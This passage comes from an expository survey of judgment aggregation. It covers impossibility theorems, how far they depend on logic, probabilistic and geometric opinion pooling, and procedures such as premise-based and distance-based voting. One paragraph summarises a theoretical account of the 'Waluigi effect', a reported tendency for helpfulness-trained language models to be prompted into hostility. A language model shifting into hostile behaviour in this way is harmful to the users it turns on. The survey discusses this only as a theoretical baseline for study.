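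The agenda of P, Q and P ↔ Q is path-connected but lacks the even-number negation property. Its minimally inconsistent sets of three are those with an odd number of rejections, such as {P, Q, ¬(P ↔ Q)}. Negating two members of such a set leaves the number of rejections odd, so the set stays inconsistent. By Nehring and Puppe's theorem, every monotonic rule that meets the other conditions is a dictatorship. Without monotonicity, however, the earlier rule of accepting whatever an odd number of members accept still works:

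| | P | Q | P ↔ Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Odd-number rule | no | no | yes |

The majority judgments contradict each other. The odd-number rule, which accepts a proposition only when an odd number of members accept it, avoids this, but it rejects both P and Q when two out of three members accept each.

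A simple arithmetical test identifies the agendas on which this rule works. Each consistent judgment set becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each accepted proposition. Adding three rows column by column gives a new row, with 1 where the total is odd and 0 where it is even. If every such sum is also a consistent row, the agenda is *affine*, which is equivalent to lacking the even-number negation property. For P, Q and P ↔ Q, the consistent rows are 111, 100, 010 and 001, and any three of them add up to the fourth. For P, Q and P ∧ Q, the consistent rows are 111, 100, 010 and 000. This agenda is not affine, because the first three rows add up to 001, which accepts the conjunction but rejects both of its parts.

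Affine agendas probably offer no real escape, since no committee would adopt the odd-number rule. Szegedy and Xu say that experts regard these agendas as outliers, and they propose a requirement stronger than non-dictatorship that would exclude them. Their algebraic methods also help to describe the non-dictatorial rules, which Mongin points out the canonical theorem does not do, since it only establishes when such rules exist. According to Szegedy and Xu, each question on an agenda that is not path-connected falls into one of four classes. In the first three, some available rule decides the question by letting either of two voters block one of the answers, by a majority of three, or by the odd-number rule, respectively. In the fourth, every available rule leaves the question to a single person.

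### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that a rule for ranking three or more options is a dictatorship if it satisfies universal domain, ranks one option above another whenever every member does, and ranks any two options based only on how members rank those two. To derive this from the canonical theorem, Dietrich and List treat a ranking as a judgment set. The agenda contains the proposition "*x* is better than *y*" for every pair of options, and a set of such propositions counts as consistent only if some ranking without ties fits it. A complete and consistent judgment set is then a ranking, and Arrow's last two conditions become unanimity preservation and independence.

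We only need to check the agenda's two properties. Here A > B means "A is better than B", so its negation is B > A.

- Given B > C, the proposition A > B implies A > C.
- Given B > A, the proposition A > C implies B > C.
- Given C > A, the proposition B > C implies B > A.

This chain leads from A > B to its own negation in three steps. Similar steps can replace either option in a pair with any other, so every proposition leads to every other and the agenda is path-connected. The agenda also meets the even-number negation condition, because negating the first two propositions in the cycle A > B, B > C, C > A gives B > A, C > B and C > A, which fits the ranking C, B, A. By Dokow and Holzman's version of the theorem, only dictatorship then satisfies the conditions on aggregation.

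This is Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. Arrow's original theorem also allows members and the group to be indifferent between options, a case the canonical theorem does not cover directly. Dokow and Holzman cover it by first deriving Allan Gibbard's theorem about oligarchies and then strengthening its assumptions. Dietrich does so by adding information about which propositions are relevant to which. Mongin finds both methods subtle but roundabout, and suspects that economists who already have direct proofs of Arrow's theorem will see little reason to use them.

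The canonical theorem also yields results unrelated to ranking. Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein studied a community whose members each say which of them belong to a certain group, assuming that at least one person belongs and at least one does not. They proved that if the verdict on each person depends only on what members say about that person, and respects unanimous opinion, then one member dictates who belongs. List showed that this problem's agenda also has both properties.

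Filmus's *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends the theory to rules that need not preserve unanimity, building on Elchanan Mossel's similar extension of Arrow's theorem. Filmus has also formalized his main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such rules include the inverse dictatorship, under which the group rejects whatever one member accepts and accepts whatever that member rejects. This rule is consistent for rankings, because reversing a ranking produces another ranking. It is inconsistent for P, Q and P ∧ Q, because if the member accepts only P, the group accepts P ∧ Q but rejects P.

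Szegedy and Xu drop the restriction to yes-or-no answers. When a group assigns jobs to candidates, for example, each job is a question with several possible answers. They prove that if a non-dictatorial rule exists for such a problem, one exists for a small number of voters. This number is three if the rule must always choose an answer that some voter gave, and at most the number of possible answers if the rule need only respect unanimity. A computer can therefore determine whether a given problem allows only dictatorial rules by checking finitely many rules.

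### How far the results depend on the logic

Dokow and Holzman describe an agenda by listing the permissible combinations of yes and no answers, without mentioning logic. A change of logic can therefore affect the canonical theorem only by changing which combinations are consistent. List and Puppe point out that quite different agendas can have the same permissible combinations. For example, one agenda contains "*a*" and "*a* or *b*", and another contains "*a* and *b*" and "if *a* then *b*". In each, one can accept both propositions, only the second, or neither, so the same aggregation rules work for the two agendas.

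Dietrich set out the few assumptions the theory needs to make about logic. A proposition and its negation must be inconsistent, every subset of a consistent set must be consistent, and every consistent set must be extendable to one that settles every question. Some proofs also need the logic to be compact, meaning that every infinite inconsistent set has a finite inconsistent subset. These requirements allow for the logic of "all" and "some", and for many logics of obligation, knowledge and necessity. According to Mongin, they exclude logics with more than two truth values and non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can overturn a conclusion. The method of proof depends on these requirements, but impossibility results may still hold for logics that don't meet them. Xuefeng Wen later found similar results for non-monotonic logics.

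Reading "if" more naturally sometimes avoids the problem. Consider a cabinet that votes on whether current emissions cause global warming (*a*), whether emissions should be cut if they do (*a* → *b*), and whether emissions should be cut (*b*). In standard logic, "if *a* then *b*" is true whenever *a* is false, so a minister who denies that emissions cause warming must accept the second proposition. Dietrich argued that this is not what people usually mean. A minister can deny that emissions cause warming and also deny that they should be cut if they did. In a logic that allows this, the only minimally inconsistent set of three is {*a*, *a* → *b*, ¬*b*}.

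List and Puppe describe a rule that then works. The cabinet accepts *b* by simple majority but accepts *a* and *a* → *b* only if at least three quarters of its members accept each. If a cabinet with an odd number of members accepted *a* and *a* → *b* but rejected *b*, at most a quarter would reject *a*, at most a quarter would reject *a* → *b*, and fewer than half would accept *b*. Together these groups are smaller than the whole cabinet, so at least one minister would have to accept *a* and *a* → *b* while rejecting *b*. No consistent minister does, so this outcome cannot occur. The rule is independent and anonymous, and it leaves the decision on emissions to an ordinary majority.

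Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, goes further and changes the logic of "and". Not every weaker logic helps. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that every proposition is either true or false, but it still lets us infer P ∧ Q from P and Q, so the contract case remains a problem. Porello has more success with linear logic, which treats premises as resources that reasoning uses up. If one euro buys a coffee and we have a euro, standard logic lets us conclude that we have both the euro and the coffee, but linear logic does not.

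Linear logic has two kinds of "and". Deriving the "additive" kind requires deriving P and Q separately from the same premises, using all of them each time. The premises P and Q don't allow this, because deriving P leaves Q unused. The set {P, Q, ¬(P ∧ Q)} is therefore consistent when "and" is additive, and Porello shows that majority voting preserves consistency in suitable fragments of linear logic and of relevant logic, which requires premises to bear on their conclusions. He suggests that members could reason classically while we judge the group's views by the weaker logic. The court would still find a contract, a breach and no liability, but these findings would not count as a contradiction in the weaker logic. However, the group could not draw a conclusion that every member would draw from the same findings. This may be acceptable for a body that only reports opinions, but a court has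 to decide whether the defendant pays.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, ask whether consistent aggregation is still impossible when a group judges only what must or may be the case, and never plain facts. They show that such judgments can be connected tightly enough to conflict, even when every proposition on the agenda has the form "necessarily *p*", "necessarily, necessarily *p*" and so on, or is the negation of such a proposition.

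The construction places possible situations around a ring. In a ring of ten, numbered 0 to 9, "necessarily *p*" could mean that *p* holds in situations 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each further "necessarily" could move this window three places round the ring. With four "necessarily"s the window covers situations 9, 0, 1 and 2, and with five it covers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Together these windows include situations 0 to 3, so the two propositions jointly imply "necessarily *p*". The two propositions and the negation of "necessarily *p*" therefore form a minimally inconsistent set of three. Since three and ten have no common factor greater than 1, repeated moves bring the window to every position, and chains of entailment connect all the "necessarily" propositions to one another.

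Nagai and Ono prove that on such agendas every rule that preserves unanimity and satisfies "positive-negative neutrality" is a dictatorship. Positive-negative neutrality requires that any pattern of votes sufficient to accept a proposition also be sufficient to accept its negation. It is stronger than independence because it rules out any burden of proof. Nagai and Ono therefore overstate their result when they describe it as a failure of independent aggregation. On their agendas a contradiction arises only when the accepted windows together cover a window that the group denies, so every minimally inconsistent set contains exactly one denial, as on the agenda of P, Q and P ∧ Q. A group that accepts each "necessarily" proposition only when all its members do will never contradict itself, because members who all accept the windows that cover another window must all accept that one too. This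 rule is independent and anonymous and preserves unanimity, so these modal agendas escape the canonical theorem in the same way as the court whose judges do not vote on the law.

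## Probabilities, preferences and intentions

The theorems so far concern people who accept or reject each proposition outright. Suppose instead that the court in the contract case treats the share of judges who accept a proposition as its probability. It then assigns probability 2/3 to the contract, 2/3 to the breach and 1/3 to liability. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) uses these figures to illustrate the step from votes to degrees of belief. The contradiction disappears because these probabilities are coherent. Someone who thought each of the three judges equally likely to be right would assign the same ones.

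Dietrich and List (2010), in *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*, classify attitudes by their role and form. Beliefs represent how the world is, and desires represent how the agent would like it to be. Judgments are all-or-nothing beliefs and probabilities are graded ones, while goals are all-or-nothing desires and utilities are graded ones. Groups can average probabilities and utilities, but the theorems of the last two sections constrain how they can aggregate judgments, and Arrow's theorem constrains how they can aggregate preferences that only rank options.

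### Averaging probabilities

*Linear pooling* gives each event A the weighted average of the members' probabilities:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. If three climate experts give an event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, equal weights yield 0.5. The rule satisfies independence, since the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. It preserves unanimity, and it makes nobody a dictator unless one member has all the weight.

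János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that linear pooling rules are the only ones that satisfy independence and preserve unanimity when there are more than two possible worlds. A possible world here is one complete set of answers to the questions at issue. Keith Lehrer and Wagner built a theory of rational consensus on linear pooling in the same period.

The proof is short. Independence means that for each event A some function D_A turns the list of members' probabilities into the group's. Take two events A and B that exclude each other but leave some third possibility open. Probabilities of exclusive events add up, so

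D_(A or B)(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y),

where x and y list the members' probabilities for A and B. If everybody gives B zero, unanimity makes the group give it zero, and the equation shows that A and "A or B" use the same function. By the same reasoning B uses it too. This single function D satisfies D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), and a function with that property whose values stay between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum. Unanimity then makes the weights add up to 1.

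With only two worlds, such as rain and no rain, other rules work. Three forecasters could, for example, adopt their median probability. The median fails with three worlds, because if each forecaster is certain of a different one, the median probability of every world is zero.

Under the theorem, a group also cannot give members more weight on the events they know most about. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and one expert alone decides the group's probability for A while another alone decides it for B. If the first is certain of A and the second is certain of B, the group's probabilities for the two events add up to 2. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) count this restriction as a real loss, since few people are equally good judges of everything.

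Linear pooling also helps to explain why yes-or-no judgments lead to dictatorship. If we write acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, a weighted average of the members' judgments is guaranteed to be 1 or 0 only if one member has all the weight. In their general theory, Dietrich and List derive linear pooling for probabilities and dictatorship for judgments from the same set of conditions, on any agenda that has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. They later issued a correction, and *An algebraic approach to general aggregation theory* has since developed the same project in more abstract mathematics.

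### What averaging loses

Two events are probabilistically independent if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. Suppose two members of a group regard two events as independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9, and so gives 0.81 to both happening. The other gives each event 0.1, and so gives 0.01 to both. If the group averages its members' probabilities, it gives 0.5 to each event and 0.41 to both, but independence would require 0.25 for both. If the group then learned that the first event had happened, it would raise its probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.82, although both members think the first has no bearing on the second.

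An outsider who did not know which member to trust could reason in this way, because the first event would be evidence that the optimist knows better. The same reasoning is stranger for a group whose members all agree that the events are unrelated. Wagner proved in 1984 that every pooling rule that satisfies the aggregation condition of independence has this defect, apart from degenerate cases such as dictatorship. Dietrich and List reply that a group need not preserve every such agreement, since some are numerical coincidences. They find it more plausible to preserve agreements that reflect the members' views about what causes what.

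Linear pooling also clashes with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose that one member of a committee gives a drug a 0.8 chance of working and another gives it 0.2. Both then read a trial result that they consider four times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. The first member's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. The average of these is 0.72. But if the committee averages before it reads the result, it starts at 0.5 and ends with odds of 4:1, or 0.8. The chair can therefore change the committee's conclusion by choosing when to pool.

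Fixed weights cause the discrepancy. If the trial result has a probability of 0.8 when the drug works and 0.2 when it does not, the first member expected it with probability 0.68 and the second with probability 0.32. Averaging their final opinions with weights of 0.68 and 0.32 gives 0.8, the same as pooling first. Pooling first therefore gives more weight to the member who thought the result more likely.

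*Geometric* or *logarithmic* pooling avoids the clash. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each world ω, after raising them to the power of their weights, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(ω) ∝ P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ.

If all members agree on how likely the evidence is in each world, learning it multiplies each member's probability for a given world by the same number. Since the weights in geometric pooling add up to 1, the pooled probability is multiplied by that number too, so it makes no difference whether the group pools or updates first. In the drug case, with equal weights, the committee moves from 0.5 to 0.8 either way. Geometric pooling also does better with the optimist and the pessimist, because it gives each of the four combinations of events a probability of 0.25 and so keeps the events independent.

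Geometric pooling does not preserve independence in general. Suppose two members agree that two events are independent and each have probability 0.5, so each of the four combinations of outcomes has probability 0.25. Both events can happen together in two ways, to which the first member gives 0.2 and 0.05 and the second gives 0.05 and 0.2. Geometric pooling gives each way 0.1 before rescaling, while the other three combinations keep 0.25. After rescaling, both events together have probability 0.21 and each event has probability 0.47, so they are no longer quite independent. The group's probability for both events is also lower than the 0.25 that every member gives. If the members had not distinguished the two ways, the group would have given 0.25 too. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore change the group's probabilities by describing the possibilities more finely, which is impossible under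 linear pooling.

The choice between the rules depends on what the pooled opinion is for. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be defended as a fair way to represent the members, but not as a way to use their evidence. Geometric pooling suits members who share their evidence. If two doctors start at 0.5 and separate tests lead each of them to 0.8, linear and geometric pooling both give 0.8, whereas the two tests together justify odds of 16:1, or a probability of about 0.94. For private evidence like this, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities without taking an average, which gives up unanimity preservation. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) surveys all these methods and others that use imprecise probabilities.

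### From probabilities back to beliefs

A court cannot simply assign liability a probability of 1/3, because it has to rule for one side. If it accepts every proposition with a pooled probability above 1/2 and rejects the rest, it finds that there was a contract and a breach but denies liability, and the original contradiction returns.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem in general, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* of 1961 shows. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Somebody who believes everything more probable than 0.99 will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and that one will win. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same inconsistency.

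Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that the two problems share a structure, with voters in place of tickets. Suppose that four people hold the four possible combinations of views on P and Q. "P or Q" then has three supporters, and so do "P or not Q", "not P or Q" and "not P or not Q". These four propositions cannot all be true, because each rules out a different person's combination, just as "ticket 7 will lose" rules out one result of the draw.

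They use this parallel to prove an impossibility theorem that does not assume independence. It concerns *structural* rules, which may depend on all the votes and all the logical relations between propositions, but not on what the propositions are about or the order of voting. The theorem applies when the members form parties of equal size, any two parties disagree about something, and the agenda is rich enough to express their differences. In such cases, if the group's judgments are consistent and the group accepts the conjunction of any two propositions it accepts, a structural rule can accept only what every member accepts.

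To see why, suppose the group of four accepts a proposition that Ann rejects. For each supporter of that proposition, there is another proposition with the same supporters, except that Ann replaces that person. Each of these propositions has the same formal features as the first, so the group must accept them all. But no individual accepts all the propositions, because each original supporter rejects the one for which Ann replaces her as a supporter, and everybody else rejects the first. Since the four people cover every possible combination of views, a conjunction that none of them accepts is a contradiction, yet the group must accept it.

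The theorem rules out many repairs to majority voting, such as accepting a majority view unless other majorities jointly undermine it. It does not rule out the premise-based procedure, which depends on knowing which propositions are the premises, or voting on propositions in sequence, which depends on their order. Douven and Romeijn concede that a voting rule may reasonably depend on what the propositions are about, and so set different standards for tax breaks and pollution limits. Their result is a reason to use such a rule, though it concerns a special pattern of disagreement and does not show how often that pattern occurs.

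Degrees of belief help a group only as long as it doesn't have to turn them into yes-or-no beliefs. If the group keeps independence and moves directly from its members' probabilities to yes-or-no beliefs, the agenda conditions of the canonical theorem reappear. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) shows that, if the group's beliefs must be deductively closed and certain further conditions hold, oligarchies are the only possible rules exactly when the agenda is path-connected and has the even-number negation property.

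### Combining beliefs with values

A group that has to act might skip yes-or-no beliefs. It could average its members' probabilities, average their utilities, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. This keeps the group coherent, but the group may then reject a plan that every member wants.

Suppose that two partners are considering a project whose value depends on an event E:

| | Probability of E | Value if E | Value if not E | Expected value |
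| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 0.8 | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Member 2 | 0.2 | −20 | +10 | +4 |
| Average | 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each partner expects to gain because each considers their preferred outcome more likely. Averaging with equal weights makes both outcomes equally likely and equally bad, so the group rejects the project. If each partner's weight is the same in both averages, the group accepts the project only when one partner has more than about 87 per cent of the weight. If the possible loss is 39 instead of 20, each partner still expects to gain slightly, but the required weight rises above 99 per cent.

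Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem extends beyond averaging. Suppose a group has one rule for combining its members' probabilities and another for combining their utilities, and these rules work for any probabilities and utilities. If the group also adopts any probabilities on which all members agree, and prefers one plan to another whenever all members do, then one member's values determine the group's. Mongin later reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He required only that the group maximize some expected utility and respect unanimous preferences. When members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, only a dictatorship, if anything, can meet these requirements.

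The partners favour the project for incompatible reasons, and any evidence about E that brought their probabilities together would end their agreement. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity", and this seems a good reason to let the group overrule it. But the partners are adults who know they disagree, and people who bet against each other are in the same position.

Both results depend on disagreement about values as well as facts. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) shows that disagreement about facts is enough if the group must base its decision on reasons. He starts with a damages claim that has the same pattern of votes as the workers' pay sacrifice. A panel of three judges follows the majority on each condition and so awards damages that all three would refuse. Nehring calls this the dilemma of the *Paretian rational*, because the panel violates the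 Pareto principle that a group should choose what all its members prefer.

If a decision requires all K conditions, the group can avoid the dilemma by accepting a condition only when more than 1 − 1/K of its members do. With three conditions, this means more than two thirds. This method does not work for all decisions. Suppose a three-member committee approves applications that meet at least two of four criteria. All three members think an application meets the first criterion, and each thinks it meets a different one of the other three. Each member would approve it, but only the first criterion has a majority, so the committee rejects it. Nehring proves that for a decision of this kind, every non-dictatorial rule contradicts the members' unanimous view on some profile if it decides each criterion separately, never counts extra support against a criterion and respects unanimity on each criterion.

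Nehring's theorem avoids a common objection to the earlier theorems, which required the group to judge the conclusion separately, as well as each premise. Nehring requires the group to judge only the premises separately, and he derives the conclusion from them. This requirement is much easier to defend because the premises have no logical connection to one another.

Replacing votes with probabilities does not remove the dilemma. Nehring describes two investors who share profits equally in a venture that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The venture is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.1. One investor gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so both put the chance of success at 0.09, which is too low to invest. But if they first average their probabilities for each event,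 they get 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 0.25 chance of success, and they invest. This is a premise-based method for probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014) develop a general method of this kind in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, pooling opinions on basic events first and letting the pooled opinions constrain the rest.

The investors could avoid the conflict by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each event, which gives 0.3 and 0.3 and therefore 0.09. No such method works for more complicated decisions. Nehring considers six independent events in three pairs, where success requires both events in at least one pair. Suppose each of three people gives two events a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.2, and no two people favour the same event. If each person's favoured events form a pair, all three put the chance of success at about 0.67. If each person's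 favoured events come from different pairs, all three put it at about 0.32. In both cases, each event receives one 0.8 and two 0.2s, so a rule that pools each event separately and treats members equally must produce the same decision. If that decision depends on whether success is more likely than not, it will contradict everyone's judgment in one of the two cases.

Linearly pooling the whole probability distribution would preserve the investors' shared estimate of 0.09. Nehring objects that the group's view of the venture would no longer follow from its views of the two events, so it could not give those views as its reasons. He argues that the Pareto principle should prevail when members share a self-interest in the outcome, as investors do, but that it has little force when they share a responsibility to others, as judges do. By this reasoning, the workers who would impose a pay cut none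 of them wants have a much stronger complaint than the judges.

### Intentions

Intentions are closer to goals than to utilities, since one either intends to do something or does not. They also have to fit together in ways that mere wishes do not. *Means–end consistency* requires that an agent who intends an end, and believes that it requires a certain means, also intend the means. Three directors can each meet this requirement while their board violates it:

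| | Intend to open a branch? | Believe it requires a loan? | Intend to borrow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board's attitudes have the form {*p*, *p* → *q*, ¬*q*}, which Dietrich and List use as their example of a minimally inconsistent set. In their theory, goals can have the same all-or-nothing structure as judgments, but their unified theorem covers only probabilities, judgments and preference rankings. The impossibility results extend to intentions insofar as the rational requirements on intentions rule out the same combinations as logical consistency.

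A single means–end requirement rules out only the combination that the board has reached. The cabinet's agenda on global warming had the same structure under the more natural reading of "if", so the same solution works here. The board can require three-quarters majorities for the branch and for the belief about the loan, and a simple majority for borrowing. Other ends that compete for the same money rule out more combinations, and whether a non-dictatorial independent rule is still possible depends on the resulting agenda.

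Treating attitudes as matters of degree helps less here than it did for beliefs. The board can average how much its directors want a new branch, but it must still either sign the loan agreement or not.

### Agents composed of agents

A recent theory abandons the separation of beliefs from desires. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026, first circulated in September 2025), Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when several agents can form a larger one that benefits them all. They are mainly interested in language models, but their definitions are general.

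An agent, in their sense, is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it gives every outcome some positive probability. The distribution expresses what the agent expects and also what it favours, and the agent's utility for an outcome *o* is log Pᵢ(*o*). A composite agent is a pool of its members' distributions. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool P than when they follow its own distribution:

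Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ] > 0.

A composition is *strictly unanimous* if every member benefits.

Under linear pooling this never happens. The weighted average of the members' gains equals their average entropy, minus the entropy of the pool, minus the pool's average divergence from the members. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a mixture of different distributions is always more spread out than the distributions it combines are on average. Divergence is never negative, so the average gain is below zero and at least one member loses.

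Under logarithmic pooling, whether strict unanimity is possible depends on the number of outcomes. It is impossible with two. When two agents differ, the pooled probability lies strictly between theirs. If they give an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the first agent gains because the pool makes its favoured outcome more likely, but the second loses. If they give it 0.4 and 0.9, they favour different outcomes and both lose. Lee and colleagues state the theorem for two agents, but it extends to any number because at least one of the two most extreme agents always loses.

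With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain:

| | Shared outcome | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Agent 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each agent nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so the pool concentrates on the outcome that both favour. Each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.33 to −0.20. The paper's general construction works the same way but uses one more outcome than there are agents. With three outcomes it therefore covers only two agents, although splitting these into identical copies yields groups of any size.

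This possibility is narrow, because the agents gain by already agreeing on what they want most. An agent that values outcomes by log Pᵢ also does best when its favourite outcome is certain, not when outcomes follow Pᵢ, so a pool can score well on this measure by being more decisive than its members. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents cannot all gain under any choice of positive weights. The result does not conflict with the theorems on judgments, because it concerns whether the members are better off, and both kinds of pooling always yield a coherent distribution.

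They also show that any agent can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents, so one cannot infer an agent's subagents from its behaviour. Replacing an agent in a larger pool with its subagents leaves that pool unchanged, but a subagent may lose from the pooling even when the agent as a whole gains. A company might likewise benefit from joining a trade association that harms one of its departments.

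Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", a reported tendency for language models trained to be helpful to become easier to prompt into hostility. They assume that training increases the weight of a helpful component but changes the language model's overall distribution by less than this increase alone would. An opposing component must then gain weight, unless a component that points the same way as the helpful one loses some. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that overall behaviour barely changes, but training for helpfulness usually aims to change behaviour. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim that the components correspond to identifiable parts of any actual model.

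## Decision procedures that keep a group consistent

A group that has to answer connected questions with yes or no cannot meet every condition in the impossibility theorems, but it can choose which one to give up. Suppose a university committee of seven has to decide whether a lecturer deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching (P) and good research (Q). Its members divide like this:

| | P: good teaching? | Q: good research? | P ∧ Q: tenure? |
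| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three members | yes | yes | yes |
| Two members | yes | no | no |
| Two members | no | yes | no |
| Votes in favour | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Majorities find the teaching good and the research good, yet a majority would refuse tenure. The committee's conclusions depend on its procedure:

| Procedure | What the committee accepts | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise-based | P, Q, P ∧ Q | independence |
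| Conclusion-based | ¬(P ∧ Q) and nothing else | completeness |
| Sequential | one of three results, depending on the order | independence |
| Distance-based | P, Q, P ∧ Q | independence |
| More than two-thirds support | P, Q and nothing else | completeness |
| Authority | whatever the authority accepts | anonymity |
| Straw vote | whatever the members settle on after discussion | a fixed rule from first votes to result |

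### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure uses only the votes on P and Q. Each passes by five votes to two, so the lecturer gets tenure. The result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is possible. It is also complete if the premises settle every other question. The procedure violates independence because it ignores the votes on tenure.

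It can therefore overrule a unanimous group, as it did with the workers' pay sacrifice. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with "or" in place of "and". Suppose three inspectors examine a bridge, and each finds a different fault that the other two deny. All three believe the bridge has a fault, but the group rejects each fault by two votes to one and so declares the bridge sound.

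The group also has to agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person may find a compound claim easier to judge than its parts. Even when everyone reasons in the same direction, a group can vote at different levels of detail, and the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz show in *Democracy and Argument* that the level can change the result. Suppose that good teaching means good lectures or good supervision, and good research means good articles or good books. One of three members approves of the lectures and the articles, another approves of the supervision and the books, and the third approves of nothing. If they vote on the four details, each fails two to one and the lecturer does not get tenure. If they vote instead on teaching and research, each passes two to one and the lecturer gets tenure.

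Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee of seven votes only on tenure and refuses it by four votes to three. It reaches no view on teaching or research, so its judgment set is incomplete. This may be enough for a body that only has to act. But the committee cannot tell the lecturer why it refused tenure, since the four who voted against it disagree about the reason.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, compare the two procedures by the share of members who hold each combination of views. Let *x* be the share who accept both premises, *y* the share who accept only P, and *z* the share who accept only Q. The conclusion-based procedure grants tenure if *x* > 1/2, and the premise-based procedure grants it if *x* + *y* > 1/2 and *x* + *z* > 1/2. Whenever the conclusion-based procedure grants tenure, the premise-based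 one does too, but not the other way round. The premise-based procedure is therefore more lenient when a decision requires every premise, but it is stricter when any one premise is enough, as with the two grounds of the criminal appeal.

### Voting in sequence

The premise-based procedure is a special case of what List calls a sequential priority rule. The group takes the propositions in a fixed order. It follows the majority on each one, unless that would contradict its earlier decisions, in which case it accepts what those decisions imply. The committee can order its three questions in six ways, which lead to three results:

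| Order of questions | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Teaching and research in either order, then tenure | good teaching, good research, tenure |
| Teaching and tenure in either order, then research | good teaching, no tenure, poor research |
| Research and tenure in either order, then teaching | good research, no tenure, poor teaching |

The committee always overrules the majority on whichever question comes last. Independence fails because its judgment on that question depends on the votes on the other two.

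This dependence on the order is called *path dependence*. List thinks it can be a virtue, since some propositions deserve priority. A legislature, for instance, should settle what its constitution says before it considers an ordinary law. But path dependence also gives power to whoever sets the order. A chair who knows how the members will vote can produce any of the three results through the order alone. The group can limit this power by fixing the order before anybody knows the members' views, but a party that makes its decisions over several months, like the one that promised tax cuts in January, has to take the questions as they arise.

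### Choosing the closest consistent judgments

A *distance-based* rule does not rank the questions. It considers every consistent and complete judgment set and picks the one that disagrees least with the members' own. The usual measure of disagreement is the *Hamming distance*, the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ, counting a proposition and its negation as one. If *d* is this distance, the group adopts the judgment set J that minimizes

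*d*(J, J₁) + … + *d*(J, Jₙ).

The committee has four candidates:

| Candidate | Distance from the three who accept both | From the two who accept only P | From the two who accept only Q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, Q, P ∧ Q | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| P, ¬Q, ¬(P ∧ Q) | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| ¬P, Q, ¬(P ∧ Q) | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| ¬P, ¬Q, ¬(P ∧ Q) | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

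The lecturer gets tenure again. The rule is also called the median rule, because the median of a list of numbers likewise minimizes the total distance to them.

A quicker way to reach this result is to start from the majority judgments, which have a total distance of only 7. They are inconsistent, so the committee has to overrule at least one majority. Overruling the four-to-three majority against tenure adds 1 to the total, whereas overruling either five-to-two majority adds 3. The rule therefore overrules the majority in the closest vote. In the original contract case, all three majorities are two to one, so the three judges' own judgment sets tie for first place and the court needs a tie-breaker.

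The distance-based rule adopts the majority judgments when they are consistent. Otherwise it violates independence, because the judgment on tenure depends on how strongly members support P and Q. The result can also depend on wording. If the agenda listed tenure under four equivalent descriptions, the total for granting it would be 20 and the lowest total for refusing it would be 19. The version of this rule that Gabriella Pigozzi first proposed in 2006 avoids the problem by comparing the situations that members' judgments describe rather than the sentences they accept.

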